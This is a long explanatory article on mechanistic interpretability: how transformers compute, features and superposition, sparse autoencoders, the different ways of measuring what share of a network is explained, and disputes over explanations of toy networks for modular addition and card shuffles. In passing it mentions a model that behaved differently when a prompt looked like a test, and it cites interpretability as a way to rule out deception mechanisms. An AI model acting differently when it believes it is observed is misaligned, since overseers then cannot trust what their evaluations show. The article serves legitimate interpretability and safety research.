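# Whether partial mechanistic explanations of neural networks extrapolate toward full coverage

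## What would it mean to explain a whole neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's internal parts and their interactions to work out how the network produces its outputs. Researchers have explained individual neurons, small groups of connected parts, and the steps by which a model answers particular prompts. Most of the inner workings of a large language model remain unexplained. Researchers disagree about whether the explained share can grow to cover a whole network, partly because they count different things when they measure that share.

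### What a transformer computes

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on a great many fixed numbers, called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. In most current language models, the calculation takes a form called a transformer. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the average error of those predictions.

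Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that can run to tens of thousands of entries in a large model. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. A layer makes two additions:

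*stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

The attention output comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Mary phoned because she was late", a head might carry information about Mary to the position of "she". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream into next-token probabilities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

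Anyone with the weights can carry out every one of these steps, so in one sense nothing is hidden. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer runs in place of the programmer's readable text. A line such as y = x + 5 means little until the reader knows what x and y stand for, and a network's weights come without variable names. The problem is worse than with ordinary software. As Olah pointed out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes straight from an objective to the weights, so there was never any source code to recover.

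Watching the network run doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of only twenty tokens. Olah responds that programmers come to understand very large compiled programs, including operating systems, without testing every input. They do this by learning to read the code, which is a finite description of what happens on all inputs.

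### Features, circuits and superposition

To read a network in this way, researchers need something that serves as a variable. They usually use the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. A feature can correspond to a single neuron, but it is often a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons' activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes the behaviour associated with it.

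A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The window, wheel and car detectors form a circuit, together with the weights between them.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing that all three have in common. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections.

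The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

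A network can store five features in two dimensions if the features are rarely active together. Each feature has an arrow of length one, the five arrows are evenly spaced around a circle, and a feature's reading is how far the stored point lies along its arrow. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1, the two neighbouring readings are 0.31, and the two far ones are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are active, the same steps set both of their readings to zero and leave a reading of 0.31 for the feature between them, which is absent.

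Spaces with many dimensions have far more nearly perpendicular directions, since the number of them grows exponentially with the dimension. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a nonlinear step removes small, rare interference but also shrinks the true values. However, researchers have not established that superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

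If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". An SAE trained on enough of these activations should learn three entries, one for each pair, but it would not show how the layer computed "cat". For that, researchers use a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP layer. A transcoder takes the layer's input and approximates its output, so a researcher could see that its "cat" feature activated because "whiskers" and "purring" were already active.

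Researchers can replace neurons with transcoder features and draw an attribution graph, which maps how the features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", led to features that promote the word "Austin". A shorter path led directly from Dallas to Austin.

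A graph of this kind is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by switching off a part of the model or replacing its activation (ablation) and seeing what changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What coverage can be a share of

Coverage is the share of a network that researchers have explained. This can mean a share of its parts, its computation or its behaviour. The remainder is whatever the explanation leaves out.

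Coverage of parts is the fraction of neurons or features that have a description. The total number of neurons is known exactly, but nobody knows the total number of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that language models have information about people who are only modestly famous, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If features can be that rare, a dictionary with a million entries might contain most of a model's features or only a small fraction. The description of a single part can also be incomplete. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that their curve detectors detect curves, including an artificial detector whose weights they set by hand, but still could not rule out that the neurons occasionally fire for something else.

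Coverage of the computation is how much of the network's performance remains when only the explained parts are used. The closer the result is to the full model's performance, the more faithful the explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP neurons of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. The model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a sample of prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This figure covers only the MLPs, because the attention layers were left unchanged and unexplained. Researchers use several formulas for this kind of coverage, and the percentage varies considerably with the formula.

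Coverage of behaviour is the share of inputs on which the explanation predicts what the network will do. It depends on which inputs are chosen and how much weight the rare ones get.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons sorts patients' letters into twenty hospital departments. Researchers write descriptions for 950 of the neurons, or 95%: one responds to words about bones, another to words about skin. When they switch off the other 50, 85% of 1,000 test letters still go to the same department as before. Then they give the descriptions to a colleague who has never seen the network and ask them to predict where it will send each letter.

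In 200 of the letters the patient mentions one complaint, and the colleague is right every time. In the other 800 the patient mentions four, and the network picks one of the four matching departments. Its choice depends on how the neurons strengthen and suppress one another, which the descriptions leave out, so the colleague has to guess and gets about 200 right. An explanation that covers 95% of the neurons therefore predicts about 40% of the network's behaviour on these letters, and about half of those correct predictions are lucky guesses.

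The 85% figure would not have given much warning. Switching off the undescribed neurons shows that the described ones are responsible for most of what the network does, but the test doesn't use the descriptions, so the result would have been the same if every description had been wrong. The choice of letters matters just as much. If the researchers had used only letters with one complaint, they would have reported that they could predict everything. And if one letter in 10,000 described a poisoning and the network sent it to the wrong department, a sample of 1,000 letters would probably not include it.

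### Full coverage, and coverage that is enough

A full explanation would have to account for every part of the network and every interaction between parts, and it would have to hold on all inputs. The file of weights already meets these conditions, since it includes every part and connection and determines every output exactly. But it isn't in a form that a person could use to foresee what the network will do or to find the cause of something it did. A full explanation must therefore also be usable, and this is perhaps the hardest requirement to define. A network may rely on features for which people have no word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, which might use some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. An explanation could list such a feature without helping readers understand it.

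The required match between explanation and network can also be more or less exact. Gabriel Goh, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in a forum comment that a faithful explanation is one that can replace the original network without affecting final accuracy. That test is demanding by present standards, but weaker than requiring a match on all inputs, because an explanation could preserve average accuracy and still fail on a single input, such as the letter about the poisoning.

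The main reason to explain a whole network is that some conclusions require a complete list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that a researcher who could enumerate every feature of a model would be much closer to showing that it contains no mechanism for behavior such as deliberate deception. If the researcher had found only 99% of the features, the mechanism might be in the remaining 1%. Leo Gao defends the aim of complete explanation in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, where the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work".

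Many other purposes need a much less complete explanation. Barez and colleagues describe work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that correlated with this awareness of being tested, and suppressed it so they could examine how the model behaved without it. They did not have to explain how the awareness arises, let alone the rest of the network. Such success is a poor guide to coverage, because explaining a very small share of the network can be enough to achieve it.

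Anyone who wants to explain a whole network has to ask what the existing partial explanations imply about the rest. Those explanations are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues call their own case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. If researchers have explained the easy parts first, the rest will be harder to explain than one would expect from the work so far. However, Olah and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that similar features and circuits form repeatedly in different networks. If so, work on one part would carry over to others, but they called their evidence anecdotal.

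## How is the explained share of a network measured?

Researchers get most published coverage figures by replacing some of a network's activations with an explained version, such as an SAE's reconstruction, and measuring how much changes. They can measure the change in the activations themselves or in the model's predictions, and the same explanation can look much better on one measure than on the other.

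### Variance explained

The most direct method compares the original activations with the reconstructed ones:

*variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from original to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from original to the mean activation)*

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that returned the mean activation every time would score 0.

The formula gives the most weight to whatever varies most, even if the model makes little use of it. It also does not measure what the dictionary entries stand for. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe an extreme case, a dictionary so large that every possible activation vector has its own entry. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct every vector perfectly from a single entry.

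Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested variance explained as a measure on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and built each activation vector by adding together about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of features to use at a time. All four explained about 71% of the variance. One kind found 43% of the true features, and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs that explain the same share of variance can therefore find very different shares of the features, and the features they miss are mostly rare.

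Variance can also be concentrated in a few directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, relatively few principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) explain much of the variance. A researcher could therefore report a high share of the variance after studying a small part of what a network represents.

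### Loss recovered and its compute equivalent

Researchers usually also want to know whether the model still works. They feed the reconstructed activations back into it, let the remaining layers run as normal, and measure the loss. To turn the result into a percentage, they compare it with the loss after deleting the component's output altogether:

*loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with explained version) / (loss with deletion − loss of full model)*

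Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Deleting a component raises the loss to 6.0, and replacing the component with its explained version gives a loss of 2.2. The loss recovered is (6.0 − 2.2) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 95%.

An explained version scores well on this measure if it preserves whatever helps the model predict text, which is an improvement on variance. But the score also depends heavily on how much deleting the component raises the loss. If the deletion had raised the loss only to 2.5, the same explained version would have scored 60%. Setting the whole residual stream to zero at some layer erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so almost any substitute looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

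The answer relies on a regularity in how models improve with training:

*loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)*

The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute the developers used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Rearranging the equation gives

*compute-equivalent share = ((loss with explained version − floor) / (loss of full model − floor))^(−1/exponent)*

If the floor in the invented example is 1.6, the full model's loss is 0.4 above it and the explained version's loss is 0.6 above it, 1.5 times as far. With an exponent of 0.15, the equivalent fraction of compute is 1.5 to the power −1/0.15, or about 0.07. The substitution that recovered 95% of the loss therefore leaves a model no better than one trained with about 7% of the full model's compute.

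Both figures are correct, but they compare the remaining error with different quantities. Loss recovered uses the increase in loss from breaking the model, which is enormous. The compute equivalent uses the reduction in loss from the last stages of training, which is small even though those stages use a great deal of compute.

The second figure, 7%, is less encouraging, but it depends heavily on the floor, which researchers have to estimate. In this example, a floor of 1.4 would give 15%, and a floor of 1.8 would give 1%. The figure also doesn't mean that researchers have explained 7% of the network's mechanisms. The damaged model may also differ from a model trained with less compute, since it might keep all of its skill at grammar but lose its ability to play chess.

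In the best-known real case, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4. When they substituted its reconstructions into the model at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, although the loss recovered was 98.2%.

A more recent paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gives only the raw increase in loss for nine smaller open models, from 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. Converting these increases into compute would require a training curve for each model. They are not necessarily small, since an increase of 0.08 on the invented curve above would reduce the compute equivalent to about 30%.

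### From one layer to the whole network

A high score at one layer is weak evidence of how a network would perform if researchers replaced every layer with its explained version. If a network has 40 layers, each replacement keeps 99% of the performance, and the errors are independent, the full replacement keeps 0.99^40, or about 67%. If each layer kept 95%, the full replacement would keep only about 13%. To keep 90% overall, each layer would have to keep about 99.7%.

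Real errors are unlikely to be independent. They could compound faster than this, because each explained layer would receive slightly wrong inputs from the one before. They could also partly cancel, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a damaged one. Finding out requires making all the substitutions at once, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the MLPs of their model to get the 50% figure.

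### Testing an account of the mechanism

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without anyone knowing what the model does with them. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a test for explanations that do specify a mechanism. The test is based on the idea that any such explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable.

Consider a small network that receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the results, and nothing else matters. If that is right, part A should do the same job whether the first number is 5 or 8. So the researcher runs the network on 5, 6, 7 but gives part A the activation it had on 8, 0, 4. Part B gets its activation from another input whose second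 number is above 3, and the supposedly irrelevant parts get theirs from inputs chosen at random. The full algorithm makes every swap that the explanation allows, all the way back to the input, and then measures the loss:

*performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled answers − loss of full model)*

The researchers shuffle the answers by pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers to other inputs, so an explanation with no connection to the task would score zero.

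Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers made three claims about how it did so. One pair of claims recovered 88% of the performance, another pair recovered 84%, and all three together recovered 72%. The score fell because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps, and so has more chances to be wrong. An explanation that permitted no swaps would score 100% and be worthless, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how specific the explanation was.

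The second case was induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has already seen. If "Anna Kowalska" appeared earlier in a text, the model expects "Kowalska" after the next "Anna". The simple account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model without MLPs, on text chosen so that induction would often help. The explanation recovered 86% after the researchers let it include more paths for information, such as those for comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one.

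The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also score an explanation too highly if it omits parts of the network that work against a behaviour, because the swaps may remove the effect of those parts as well. A mathematical proof about the network's accuracy would be a stricter test, and researchers can also check whether an explanation predicts the model's mistakes.

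A few months after publication, one of the authors commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right. From the actual scores, the author couldn't tell whether the explanations were useful or so incomplete as to be "basically useless". The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

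### Scoring descriptions

When the explanation is a sentence about a neuron or feature, researchers commonly give the sentence to a language model and ask it to predict when that unit will be active. In the original version, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the language model estimates the activation on each token:

*description score = correlation between predicted and actual activations*

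A perfect description of a unit scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. This scoring takes a lot of compute, so other researchers use tests that need less. In detection, the language model uses the description to pick out the passages in which the unit is active. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the unit is active on those tokens.

A broad description can score too high on such tests. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high score, although it also wrongly predicts activity in "the bus stop" and "stop here". It has good recall (it covers the cases where the feature is active) but poor precision (many of its predictions are false alarms). Checking for false alarms takes much more text, and the problem gets worse with larger dictionaries, whose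 features are rarer and more specific. As in the hospital example, even a perfect description of when a unit is active leaves out how that unit affects others.

One way to connect descriptions with performance is to use them to run the model. Gao and colleagues automatically generated a crude token pattern for each entry in an SAE and used the patterns to predict which entries would be active and how strongly. They turned the predictions back into activations and fed them into GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The loss was lower than if they had explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, but this test comes closer than the others to what people would want coverage to mean, because only information in the written descriptions gets through.

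### Why a score needs a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from AI research in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the neuroscientists had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance results.

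In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest models.

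The descriptions of the random networks could still be correct. Even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is correctly described as "active on the word cat". Heap and colleagues confirmed that the scores depended on this regularity. When they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores dropped almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but remained tied to one or a few in the random ones. The scores did not reflect this effect of training, and an average description score can be high without it.

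Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85. When the researchers used individual features to edit what the model had stored about a subject, the partly random SAEs scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

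One of these controls was not fully random. It kept each dictionary entry within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction, which in a space with thousands of dimensions still lets the entry move much closer to a real feature. An entry that started at right angles to a feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. The result still shows that these scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, but it is weaker evidence that trained SAEs have failed to find them.

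Méloux and colleagues propose turning the comparison with random networks into a routine statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and record the score, then repeat the whole procedure on many randomised copies:

*p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)*

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

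One test compares probes, simple classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations, on a trained network and on copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random copies of BERT. Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves, and random layers preserve it. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of places did significantly better on the final layers than on the same layers with random weights, so the model had apparently learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

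A random control can't help when two explanations of a trained network fit equally well. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and could report a complete explanation in which B plays no role. Another researcher could switch off A and report the same about B. Each explanation leaves none of the output unexplained but omits half the mechanism. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 would reveal the omission in the explanation that mentions only B, because the network outputs 1 while that explanation predicts 0.

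A faithful explanation can also include parts it doesn't need. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits that other researchers had published. They could remove 20% of the connections from two of those circuits with little effect on how well each circuit approximated the model.

The remedies are mostly good research practice. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which question and which inputs an explanation is for, to report how much the result varies when they repeat the analysis, and to list all explanations that fit equally well. They also suggest milder controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a half-trained copy of the model, which can show where in the network or when in training a structure appears. Many of these checks take little compute even for large models,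 because they need no retraining.

### Every score depends on the inputs

All of these measures are averages over a collection of text, and changing the collection can change the explanation as well as the number. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at unit 221 in BERT's last layer (they call it a neuron, but it is one entry of the layer's output vector and not part of an MLP). The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

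Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have come away with a clear but misleading description. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 25 units and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections. Random directions in the activation space looked just as meaningful as single units. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of cases for random directions, 80% for single units and 14% for sentences picked at random. The researchers attribute this to the way BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so that the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The study relied on the ten most activating sentences in each collection, so it is mainly a warning about descriptions based on extreme examples.

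Rare failures, like the misdirected letter about the poisoning, barely affect these averages. In the invented example with 95% of the loss recovered, suppose one token in 1,000 comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Suppose too that the explained version's loss on those tokens is higher by a further 5, so it gives the right token about 1/150 as much probability. The average loss rises by 0.005, and the loss recovered falls from 95% to 94.9%.

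This problem came up again in late 2026, in a dispute over single neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted on 14 November, testingthewaters (2026) responded to new claims that most neurons are easy to interpret by asking which prompts the researchers had used. The pseudonymous author would like to see such claims tested on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, "glitch tokens" that set off strange behaviour, the system prompts developers use to instruct a model, and jailbreaks. The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the claims would fail on any of these. But people want to explain models partly to anticipate behaviour that ordinary use has not revealed, and ordinary text is a poor place to look for it. The GPT-4 result has a similar limitation, since Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens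 and acknowledged that these might be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behaviour. For any new kind of input, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should at least predict what the model will do better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

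## Has any network been explained completely?

Researchers have completely explained at least one trained network, by a demanding standard, but it has only ten weights. They have also explained most of what some much larger networks do, on tasks with a simple mathematical structure. They often called these explanations complete, and other researchers then found gaps.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. During training it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these, and much later it began to get the others right,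 a delay that researchers call grokking.

The model turned out to treat numbers as angles. It works out 100 + 50, which comes to 37 on this clock, as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle. Each step of 1 goes 14/113 of the way round, or about 44.6°. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 140° and 50 is at 70°.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into a point at 210°, the sum of the two angles. The model stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so this step relies on the identity *cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y* and a similar one for the sine.
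3. For every possible answer, the final weights compute the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 210°. The number 37 is also at 210°, so it scores 1, the highest possible value.
4. The model does the same on four more circles, with steps of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, and adds up the scores. One circle would not be enough, because 45 is at 207° on the first circle and scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only 1.4.

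Ablations support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies (the step sizes) from the model's outputs, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the explanation uses, a sine and a cosine for each circle, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions instead gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the model would get by guessing.

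The evidence for individual neurons was less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the test left the other 79 neurons in place.

### How the explanation changed

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a similar transformer computed the sum differently. Its attention was fixed, so it could only average the two points on each circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The paper called this method the Pizza and the original one the Clock.

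The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't determine whether the answer is 12 or 10. The model compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

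When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this model's outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula could easily have concluded that it was mostly right and that the other 25% was noise.

Both accounts also had a gap in the middle, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Researchers knew which sines and cosines went into the MLP and which came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. For Pizza models, Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron:

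*sum over neurons of ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) ≈ constant × cos(s − t)*

Here s is the angle of the correct sum, t is the angle of a possible answer, and φ is an offset that differs between neurons. (The formula leaves out the width of each rectangle and a factor for how far apart the two inputs are.) Because the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, the rectangles' total area comes close to the exact area, which is largest when t equals s. The researchers used this to bound the MLP's error without running it on every input.

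Even the distinction between Clock and Pizza is now in doubt. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all the earlier accounts describe versions of one procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers and only the correct answer fits every set well. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Taken together, the inputs to all the neurons for one circle formed nearly the same flat disc in both models, as one would expect from averaging. They concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally.

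In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* still treated exactly how a trained network uses its circles to add as an open question. Every revision of the explanation has kept the circles, but researchers have repeatedly changed their account of how the network combines them. The ablations on frequencies could not test that part of the explanation.

### A dispute over shuffles

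Something similar happened with networks that learn to combine shuffles. Such a network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to this task. In its explanation, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network. It reported neurons that help rule out particular facts about the result, such as card 1 ending up in position 5. Together, the 25 facts of this kind identify the shuffle.

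Stander and colleagues also wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the network, and they supported this with experiments on its activations. But they admitted that understanding why the two interpretations differed had taken extensive effort, and that it was very hard to be confident in any conclusion, even in a setting this simple.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation more strictly, by whether it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but that proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a minimum accuracy. The guarantee has to hold whatever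 the unexplained parts do, so the proof assumes that each of them lowers accuracy as much as it could.

They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and it copies whatever it gives weight to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them, averaged over the 151 models, show the trade-off:

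| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assumes the worst case for numbers well below the largest | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95.3% proof works because the head's output is a weighted average. If no smaller number alone can cause a wrong answer, no mixture of them can. The 70.2% proof also relies on the finding that some quantities inside the model hardly depend on one of the numbers. Without that finding, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%, so a better explanation gives a better guarantee.

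Even so, these models are almost always right, and the shorter proofs cannot show it. One reason is that small errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by 0.01, in random directions. The differences mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof that can't establish why they cancel must allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way and the total is 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately simplified each of the matrices that determine the head's attention. Their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

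They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up. If so, some networks may have no short explanation that passes this test, even after researchers have found all the structure in them.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to the dispute over shuffles. They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles and turned Stander and colleagues' explanation into a proof, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. They could not base a proof on the matrix explanation, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

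Their own explanation combines the two. In a typical case, the network stores five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, and shuffling the cards rearranges the arrows in the same way. Proofs based on this explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The proofs guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half. Yet all the networks they examined had the properties that both earlier groups had noticed.

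A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because a tighter proof might have guaranteed more. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier explanations were partly right. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network where they knew the explanation could not hold, the results still seemed to support it, so those experiments were weak evidence for the explanation.

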